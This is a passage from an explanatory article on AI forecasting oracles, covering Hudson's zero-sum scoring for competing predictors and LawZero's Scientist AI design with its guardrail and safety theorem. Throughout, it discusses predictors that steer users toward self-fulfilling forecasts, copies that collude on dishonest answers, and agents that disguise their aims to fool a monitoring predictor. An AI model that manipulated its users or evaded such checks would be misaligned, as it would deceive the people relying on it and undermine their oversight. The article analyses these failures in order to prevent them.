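| First gives B 90 percent, second honest | B | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Both give B 90 percent | B | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors call A hopeless, either can gain 0.25 by forecasting A accurately. The government believes the accurate forecast because it is more favourable, chooses A, and discovers the other predictor's error. If both exaggerate B's chances, either can gain 0.64 by forecasting 10 percent instead. The government still chooses B because the other predictor's forecast of 90 percent is more favourable, and B probably fails. Neither pair of false forecasts is therefore an equilibrium, meaning a set of forecasts in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own.

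If the government believed the less favourable forecast instead, either predictor could get A rejected by calling it hopeless, and no one would find out whether that was true. A similar weakness affects some theoretical models of reasoning in which imaginary traders set an agent's beliefs by betting. A trader can bet that the best action will end in disaster, so the agent never takes it and the bet is never settled. Hudson thinks zero-sum competition could fix this with minor changes to the models.

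### What the theorems guarantee

Hudson's theorems assume a finite list of actions and outcomes and a user who can consistently rank any two probability distributions. By far their strongest assumption is that every predictor knows the true probabilities.

The main theorem applies to two or more predictors with zero-sum scoring and a user who believes the more favourable forecast. Under these conditions, every equilibrium leads to the action the user would choose if they knew the truth, and every predictor's forecast for that action is honest. Predictors don't lower their scores by being honest about the other actions, but they aren't strictly required to be. The theorem doesn't show that predictors will reach an equilibrium, although honest reporting by all of them is always one.

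Forecasts for the rejected actions can therefore be wrong, but a competing predictor can exploit large errors about good alternatives. Suppose B's true chance is 45 percent and one predictor forecasts 35. The other can get B chosen by forecasting just over A's 50 percent, and it scores better because it is off by about 5 points instead of 10. If B's true chance is 10 percent, the second predictor would have to overstate it by more than 40 points to get B chosen, so the first can forecast anything from 0 to 50 percent without scoring worse. The forecasts may not show exactly how bad a rejected plan was.

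Hudson proves several extensions:

- **Averaging.** The user can average the two forecasts if their preferences satisfy the independence axiom, meaning that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which they prefer. With three or more predictors, one honest forecast may not move the average enough to rescue a good action. Hudson repairs this in the preprint by occasionally leaving a random predictor out of the average.
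- **Random choice.** The user can choose at random among only those actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth, and still get honest forecasts for all of them. They never have to risk the catastrophic actions that the remedy of Chen and colleagues would include.
- **Seeking disagreement.** If the user always takes an action on which the forecasts differ, when there is one, the predictors have to be honest about every action. But the slightest noise in the forecasts would then lead the user to an arbitrary action, possibly a terrible one.
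- **Uniqueness.** Any symmetric scoring rule that achieves the main result must have this zero-sum form. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

The user can also handle a long list of actions by dividing it in half, asking what would follow from continuing the search in each half, keeping the better half, and repeating until one action is left. With a million actions, this takes 20 comparisons. Alternatively, a separate predictor, scored in the ordinary way, can forecast which action the user will end up choosing. The user then needs only one comparison, between that action and all the others taken together.

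Long lists matter because a forecast about a vaguely described action can influence how the action is carried out. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap. Similarly, a forecast that a licensing law will fail could discourage the officials who enforce it, and so come true. The government would need to ask about a law with a particular budget, number of inspectors and so on, until the forecast could affect little else.

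### The experiments

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A neural network with random settings determined the true probability of each outcome after each action. A simulated user with randomly generated preferences was more likely to take an action the better its forecast looked. When two forecasts differed, the user believed the more favourable one.

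The predictors were neural networks trained with a logarithmic penalty. Hudson let the training program take account of how each forecast changed the user's choice, which rewards steering directly. This is a harder test than most ordinary training would provide. The first experiment compared three kinds of training:

- The baseline had no protection against steering.
- In the "exact" version, the predictor competed against a copy of itself that made identical forecasts.
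- In the other competitive version, dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, made one network produce two different forecasts, which then competed.

Hudson used dropout in all three so that it wouldn't distort the comparison. Manifund's *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, a report on the project, notes that dropout also avoids having to train a second model.

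The baseline predictor became the most accurate about the actions the user chose, because it had steered the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. At about that point, the user's utility (how well the outcomes met the user's preferences) stopped improving. Both competitive versions improved on both measures of accuracy, and the user's utility kept rising, to a higher level than with the baseline. The differences from the baseline were statistically significant.

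Hudson's explanation is that steering reinforces itself. When the forecast for an action is poor, training pushes the predictor to steer the user away from that action. Training also discourages corrections to the forecast that would make the user more likely to choose the action, so the forecast stays poor.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. The experiment compared the two competitive versions with training that ignored the forecast's effect on the user's choice, much as training on historical records does. All three reduced steering. The exact version did about as well as the historical kind. The dropout version worked faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the user better results than the other two, but its advantage was statistically significant only over the historical kind. Hudson speculates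 that small differences between the two forecasts help because the more accurate one scores better if the user chooses the action on which they differ.

The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used squared error, added predictors, trained first on historical data, or limited the user to actions with above-median expected utility.

Exact competition closely matches historical training because a predictor that competes with an identical copy scores zero on every action, so it can't improve its score by changing the user's choice. The training signal then only corrects the predictor's errors, as it does in historical training. Developers who can remove the reward for steering from the training signal therefore gain little from exact competition. Competition is more useful against a predictor that works out for itself which forecast will score best, because developers can't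 remove that calculation from its reasoning. The experiments provide little evidence about such a predictor, since their small networks were trained to steer and didn't need to reason about it. The simulated user in the main experiments also had some chance of taking any action, whereas the main theorem concerns a user who always takes the action that looks best.

### When one predictor knows more

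If the predictors have different information, the unpredictability still cancels but the incentive to steer can return. Suppose the second predictor has no information and forecasts 50 percent for everything. Its squared error is then 0.25 whatever happens, so the first predictor's score is 0.25 minus its own error, which is ordinary scoring with a constant added.

Suppose the government averages the two forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 50 percent for A and 30 percent for B, the government chooses A, and the predictor's expected score is zero. If it instead gives A a zero percent chance, the average for A drops to 25 percent, the government chooses B, and the predictor's expected score is 0.16. Using the more favourable forecast for each action doesn't solve the problem either, because the ignorant predictor's forecasts keep both actions at 50 percent or higher.

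Smaller gaps in knowledge between predictors create smaller incentives for dishonesty, but a capable predictor could look for the actions its rival is worst at predicting. Even when the predictors are honest, differences in knowledge cause a problem, because a user who believes the most favourable forecast will tend to choose actions that one of them has overestimated.

Two copies of one model have nearly the same information. Hudson considers unequal information less worrying in this case, and notes that dropout made the forecasts differ without leading to dishonesty. But the differences from dropout are random and favour neither forecast for long. Two models trained on different data could have lasting advantages over each other, which Hudson lists as an open theoretical problem.

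One commenter suggested dividing the work between two AIs instead. One recommends an action and is rewarded for how well things turn out, while the other forecasts the result of that action and is scored for accuracy. The two don't need the same information. However, the user has to rate the result, and Hudson objects to rewarding experts this way because an outcome could change what the user values or prevent an honest rating. The recommending AI would also have a reason to pursue good ratings, which makes it much more like an agent than an oracle.

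### Copies that cooperate

Two copies of one model have equal knowledge, but they may cooperate easily. Cooperating can't raise both scores, because the scores add up to zero. But it needn't lower either score, since both copies score zero when they give the same dishonest forecast. If they shared some goal besides the score, they could agree on forecasts that served it. The only obstacle would be that either copy could gain by breaking the agreement.

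That chance matters to a copy that treats the other's forecast as fixed, as causal decision theory requires. An acausal copy would expect the other's forecast about A to match its own, whether or not its own is accurate. Since any two matching forecasts score zero, the scoring rule gives it no incentive to forecast accurately. The method therefore works only if training produces causal predictors, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

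Training offers some protection against two predictors giving the same dishonest answer. If they did this often during training, an adjustment that made one of them more honest would raise its score. The problem would be much harder to correct if they did it only on rare and important questions.

### Effects that bypass the decision

Asking an oracle to predict the outcome of each option removes the prediction's influence only if that influence acts through the user's choice. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a bank is to fail with a rescue loan and without one, and depositors see the answers. Even with the loan, a forecast of likely failure could start a run that makes the bank fail, while a reassuring forecast could prevent the run. Either forecast could therefore come true, and specifying the loan doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. The regulator would have to keep the forecasts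 secret or specify the depositors' behaviour as well.

Zero-sum scoring can still help with a forecast that everybody reads, if the operators decide in advance which predictor's forecast to publish. The other predictor receives that forecast, takes its effect into account, and makes its own sealed forecast. If the published forecast is *p* and the true probability becomes *f*(*p*), the sealed forecast will be *f*(*p*), and the first predictor's expected score is −(*p* − *f*(*p*))². For the candidate in the earlier example, the best forecast to announce is now the self-fulfilling 33 percent instead of 0 percent. If a bank has two self-fulfilling forecasts, both score zero, so the scoring no longer favors the more predictable one, but the predictor may still publish the one that ruins the bank.

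A predictor that can act in the world could also influence outcomes directly. One reader imagined a predictor that bribes the leading candidate to drop out and then bets on the opponent. Hudson agreed that such a predictor could make its own forecasts more accurate, but replied that by default a predictive model can only make predictions. This reply is reasonable for an oracle that is confined to giving answers, but it means that the scoring rule doesn't remove the need for confinement.

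### Forecasts too large to read

The government example has only two outcomes, success and failure. A forecast of a treaty's effects on the world could have thousands, and the user would have to compare whole probability distributions over them. Hudson says this becomes difficult at around ten outcomes. The theorems take the user's preferences as given, so they don't protect a user who misreads an honest forecast, or one who chooses an action because the predicted observations look good while something terrible happens out of sight.

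Hudson suggests a process like a debate, in which AIs propose ways to group similar outcomes. Ideally, the first AI would use as few groups as it could without leaving out a division that would change the user's mind, and an opponent would look for one it had left out. The underlying forecast limits what either can claim, so they can mislead the user only by choosing which truths to show, though that still leaves them considerable room. Hudson would use separate models for the forecasts and the debate, so that the aim of persuading the user doesn't affect the forecasts.

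Hudson also considered applying zero-sum scoring to decision markets, and found that pairing off the traders would make the markets work. But if two predictors already give honest forecasts, there is little reason to run a market.

### Adding competition to pre-training

In pre-training, a model's predictions can't affect the text it learns from, so there is no decision to steer. In a forum reply, Hudson agreed that zero-sum competition is hard to fit into pre-training. Hudson was also unsure how training a model on text that its predictions can't affect could give it incentives that carry over to predictions people act on.

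If pre-training produces a predictor that steers, Hudson thinks developers might be able to train it to stop in controlled situations, provided it is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the current question. The second experiment partly tested this idea. A predictor that also optimized for later questions could avoid steering in the controlled situations in order to steer once people relied on it. Hudson considers such a predictor dangerous whether or not it steers during training.

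Developers could also mix artificial decisions into pre-training. Human decisions would probably cost too much, but simple AI decision-makers could replace them, and Hudson expects that older language models could write many of the examples. The model might then learn to avoid steering only in situations that resemble those examples, though Hudson thinks this would be a somewhat unnatural lesson. The toy experiments can't show whether this would happen, because their predictors never had to advise on a kind of decision that was missing from their training.

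## Can training be designed so that steering is never rewarded?

Hudson's competition removes the reward for steering when predictors advise on a choice between listed actions. Bengio and colleagues at LawZero want to remove that reward from training altogether. Their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI predictor requires that no part of training depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. If developers can follow this rule, training never rewards steering. A predictor that steers could still arise by accident, and the paper gives a mathematical argument that this is very unlikely but reports no experiments.

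### Facts and records of who said what

A language model learns to continue human text, much of which is false, self-interested or written to persuade. LawZero would therefore rewrite the data before training, a step it calls contextualization. Every record becomes either a factual statement or a communication act. Factual statements are direct measurements, program outputs and proven results. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is false, but the data can truthfully record that the Flat Earth Society made it on its website in 2025.

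When a record shows that somebody asserted *X*, a component called the Explainer must include "*X* is true" among the possible explanations, and the predictor must assign it a probability. Suppose a bank's chairman tells a newspaper that his bank is sound. In this invented example, 70 percent of such banks are sound, and chairmen call their banks sound 95 percent of the time when they are and 90 percent of the time when they aren't. His statement raises the probability that the bank is sound only from 70 to 71 percent. A model that had learned to continue newspaper articles might instead repeat his claim.

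*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the internet were flooded with claims that the Earth is flat, such a predictor would mainly learn about the people who make them. The same step reduces the danger that a model asked for brilliant research will imitate a hostile AI. Users of Scientist AI ask whether a statement is true, so the predictor doesn't have to infer who would have written it.

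Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. They expect it to make occasional errors. The most serious would be labelling a false claim as a fact, because the predictor would then treat that claim as true.

### The target of training

LawZero's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from updating initial beliefs on evidence. The initial beliefs, called the prior, give some probability to every causal model of the world that the system can express, and more to shorter ones. Each model then gains or loses probability according to how well it explains the data. If *P*₀ is the prior and *D*ₙ is a fixed dataset of *n* records, the posterior probability of a statement *y* in a context *x* is

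*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Training must use a penalty that is zero only if the predictor's answer, *Q*(*y* | *x*), equals *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) for every question in a very large family. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) regardless of what effects the answer will have. An honest answer can still be wrong, for example because the data are poor.

Hudson and Treutlein describe how honest and steering oracles fit historical records equally well, so training on those records does not determine which one results. Defining the target for every question addresses this problem. The penalty here also covers questions about the future, including those about the effects of the predictor's own answers, so an oracle that distorts its answers to them no longer gets a perfect score.

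But nobody can calculate *P*ₙ for such questions. Developers can compare a forecast about an old bank failure with what happened, but for next year's failures they can only check whether the predictor's answers are consistent with each other and with what it has learned from the past. Bengio and colleagues state what the penalty must achieve but don't give a complete formula for it, so how well their solution to underspecification works depends on the penalty developers manage to build.

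### No signal from the predictor's effects

The rule against rewarding consequences applies to the penalty, how training adjusts the network, and which version developers keep. Developers usually save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and release the best one. Under LawZero's rule, they may compare checkpoints on the fixed dataset but not by their accuracy after release, because the most accurate checkpoint might be one that steered. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that this kind of selection can produce steering even when each program learns myopically.

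LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the incentive with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict the team's result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. He couldn't do this if he predicted only matches that were already over.

Training must not reward answers for their imagined consequences either. Bengio (2025) warned in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a system could use its model of the world to work out how a biased answer might reduce its later errors, even if it had never interacted with anyone during training.

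The predictor still has to learn about effects, so its training includes questions about what would follow from publishing a given figure. Training treats that figure as fixed and never adjusts it in light of the predicted reaction. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases to the data in which predictions do affect outcomes, so the network can learn how this works. Unlike erasure, the method doesn't require anyone to go without an answer. But it also supplies no real cases for checking the predictor, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions as an open problem.

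### Relabelling the future

Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a mathematical condition, which they call consequence-invariance. It applies to two futures that share the same past and are equally probable under the prior, such as one in which a fair coin lands heads tomorrow and one in which it lands tails. A predictor with no preference between them should give the same probabilities if the two futures are swapped everywhere, in the questions as well as the answers.

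Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question,

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*).

The posterior passes this test, because σ changes neither the prior nor the data. A network with random initial settings will almost certainly fail it. The requirement therefore applies to training, which must give a predictor *Q* and its relabelled version σ*Q* the same penalty, and must be as likely to change σ*Q* into σ*Q*′ as to change *Q* into *Q*′.

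The paper's example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Its chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. An oracle could steer the number to 10 by forecasting a 75 percent chance of a rise whenever the number was below 10 and a 25 percent chance whenever it was above. Swapping up and down exposes this oracle. An invariant oracle that forecast a probable rise at −5 would have to forecast a probable fall at +5, but this one forecasts a probable rise at both.

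The condition does not constrain answers about anything the past already settles, because no permitted relabelling changes those facts. It still applies if the predictor's own published answer could affect the result. It also gives no protection when the relabelling does not change the oracle's goal. An oracle that always pushed the number towards zero would pass the mirror test, since zero is its own mirror image. A useless predictor that answered 50 percent to everything would also pass.

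Steering towards predictability can also pass the mirror test. Suppose an oracle forecasts a 75 percent chance of a rise whenever the number is positive and a 75 percent chance of a fall whenever it is negative. Away from zero, its expected squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for an oracle that always forecasts even odds. Rewarding accuracy after release would favour the first oracle without favouring rises over falls.

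Other relabellings might expose it, but the protection depends on how many relabellings the predictor's questions can express. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse this. They also haven't established exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences, and they say the condition is hard to test from a system's answers alone. The plain ban looks like the more dependable protection against an oracle whose goal is a more predictable world.

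### From a prediction to a published answer

The predictor doesn't publish anything itself. An outer program, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, decides what to release. The program looks for a fixed point, a number *q* that the predictor would still endorse if the program published it:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*)).

The word "do" means that the program sets the figure, so the figure isn't evidence about the past. For the candidate whose chance of winning is 0.2 + 0.4*q*, the only solution is 33 percent. The earlier bank example has two solutions, 30 and 80 percent.

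The patient's doctors treat him only if his forecast risk exceeds 70 percent. No number satisfies the equation in his case, and the program may publish the one that comes closest, which is 70 percent. An oracle scored on accuracy would give the same forecast, which leaves him untreated.

Before publishing an answer, the program also applies the guardrail, which checks whether the answer would make a specified harm more likely than silence would. If publishing would raise the log-odds of the harm (the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability) by a set limit or more, the program returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number.

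Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harmful event is the bank's failure, which has a 40 percent chance if the program publishes nothing, and that the limit on the rise in log-odds is 0.5. Publishing a forecast of 80 percent would raise the log-odds of failure by 1.8, so the program withholds it. Publishing 30 percent would lower them, so the program may release that forecast. Log-odds make the test strict for rare disasters. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 increases the log-odds by 2.3, more than a rise from 40 to 80 percent does.

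LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing the first figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no number.

If the patient's doctors would treat him without a forecast, the guardrail would protect him, because publishing 70 percent would raise his risk of death from 10 to 90 percent. But if they wouldn't, publishing 70 percent does no additional harm and the program may release it, even though a warning of 90 percent would probably have saved him. The guardrail blocks harmful answers without searching for ones that would prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that giving no answer is the cautious choice and say that cases where it is dangerous need a separate analysis.

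Small risks can also add up. If the limit is 0.05 and the program publishes 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.04, a risk of one in a thousand grows to about 5 percent. The safety case therefore also needs the assumption that the total risk would stay acceptable even if the predictor matched the posterior perfectly. One way to arrange this is to set a total risk budget and divide it among the answers.

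### Whether consequences come back in

The outer program is allowed to choose answers for their effects. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, Bengio and colleagues let the program's audited criteria favour the one with the lowest predicted harm. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits to the least about the future.

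In the bank example, where the self-fulfilling forecasts are a 30 and an 80 percent chance of failure, both rules could lead to 30. If the forecasts were 20 and 70 percent instead, the rules would give different answers. The rule that prefers the less committal forecast would pick 70, because it is closer to even odds, and the bank would then probably fail. A program that minimises predicted harm would publish 20.

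Consequences do matter here, so someone has to decide which outcomes are better. It is better to put this decision in an explicit rule outside the predictor than in the predictor itself, because people can read and change the rule, and its results don't feed back into training. But the rule relies on the predictor's estimates of harm, and a search through many answers would tend to select those whose harm the predictor had underestimated.

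Developers could also reintroduce the forbidden signal manually by adjusting the selection criteria whenever published forecasts turned out to be inaccurate. This would gradually favour criteria that made the system steer. Bengio and colleagues' list of acceptable criteria includes performance on the fixed dataset and predicted harm, but not accuracy after release.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

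Even if training never rewards steering, it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering at all. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

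To define the two factors, the paper sorts predictors into bands with roughly equal training penalties. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band while the network's settings are still random. *C*_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. With invented values of one in a billion for *R*_shell and 1,000 for *C*_bad, the probability would be at most one in a million. If *C*_bad were a billion instead, the limit would be 100 percent and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The paper says that neither factor can be directly computed in practice.

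The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that training multiplies the dangerous share by no more than *C*_bad. The safety case therefore depends on less formal arguments that both factors are small.

They argue that *R*_shell should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

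Bengio and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The qualification matters because a single bad generalisation can cause many mistakes in a neural network. For example, a predictor that underrated all slow-building harms might approve all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in 10,000 had this flaw, the dangerous share would be at least 10⁻⁴. They acknowledge in an appendix that the argument weakens if the training penalty barely detects the kind of errors that are dangerous.

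It would also be hard to measure *R*_shell. For a well-trained predictor, the relevant band contains networks whose randomly chosen settings happen to predict equally well, and these are so rare that nobody could collect a sample by trying settings at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. They also propose training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar penalties. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

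A comparison with Go shows why *C*_bad matters as much as rarity. Bengio estimates that if only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs win anyway because training rewards them for winning. Scientist AI's training does not reward harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it does reward, such as accuracy or consistency.

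This is a good reason to expect *C*_bad to be far smaller than with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that *C*_bad is small enough. A predictor of human affairs has to represent plans and deception well, and training rewards that skill. Networks that have it might be more likely than others to develop goals of their own. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a general essay on that danger, warns that blocking the known arguments for why a system might develop hidden goals is not a strong argument that it won't.

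The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on the claim about *C*_bad. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so using it behind the guardrail becomes as safe as using the posterior there. But this holds only in the limit, and developers have to stop training before they reach it.

Both results also measure danger by the posterior's own estimates. If the dataset contains no evidence that a chemical is toxic, a predictor that helps people make it may not count as dangerous. For the same reason, the argument requires that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to push the posterior towards a harmful outcome.

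### Later datasets, other predictors and hidden knowledge

Each training run uses a fixed dataset, but the next dataset may record what happened after people read the previous predictor's answers. Over several runs, this resembles the repeated retraining that draws forecasts towards self-fulfilling ones. Scientist AI has some protection if the records include the published forecast, because a later predictor could then learn that a warning caused a bank run rather than that the bank had been weak. Bengio and colleagues add that no run rewards a predictor for influencing the data that its successors will learn from. But if developers chose between designs by how well earlier predictors had performed in use, they would be selecting across runs for the predictors' effects on the world.

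The guarantee also covers only a single predictor. The paper leaves open whether it holds when several predictors interact, such as when rival oracles respond to each other's forecasts.

Another gap is that the predictor might have information that its answers leave out. Bengio accepts this, but argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust the answers it gives with confidence. Operators can ask about the probability of an uncertain event, such as whether the posterior chance of harm is between 90 and 95 percent, and that question has a definite answer. If the predictor can't confidently place the risk below the permitted level, the operators don't go ahead.

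This works only if words keep their ordinary meaning inside the predictor. If its concept of "harm" drifted, the guardrail would confidently assess something other than harm. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of unobserved statements would drift during training. He had arguments that this wouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested testing for it by comparing the predictor's use of words with an ordinary language model's.

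The safety case doesn't extend to agents that use the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes such agents as a current research direction. Bengio and colleagues would let an outer program search databases or run code for the predictor, as long as any component that learns to choose these steps is rewarded only for better predictions. If developers instead trained the predictor on the results of its actions, the safety case would no longer apply.

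### Criticism and the prospects for a test

Much of the independent criticism concerns the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same kinds of alignment failures as agents, and it questions whether an AI that can't model itself could predict the world. Another critic objected, much as Heitzig does, that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make worse forecasts.

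The 2026 design deals with much of this second objection, because the predictor can now estimate what would follow from publishing each answer. It does not resolve a further objection, that a capable predictor may form hypotheses about itself and that any systematic errors in its model of the world could have the same effect as goals.

Critics also doubt that the guardrail could control an agent more capable than the predictor, since the agent might disguise the purpose of its actions. *AI Safety*, a September 2026 article by Bengio and Qinghua Lu, recommends using the predictor alongside other protections, such as restricted access, independent checks and monitoring that the agent can't observe. These would help if the agent fooled the predictor, but they also make the system's safety depend on more than the theorem. The article presents Scientist AI as a set of design requirements and reports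 no tests of it.

In his April interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that building the system and demonstrating it convincingly would take a lot of engineering and more computing power over the next year or two. Wiblin notes that critics expect the design to be less sound in practice than in theory and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

A cheaper experiment would be to train an existing language model further with LawZero's data format and objective, which Bengio and colleagues say could provide evidence of better safety and reasoning. However, their design starts from a network with random settings, while a language model has already learned to imitate people, including their goals and deceptions. A good result would therefore support the data format and objective, but *R*_shell and *C*_bad would still be unknown for a predictor trained from scratch.
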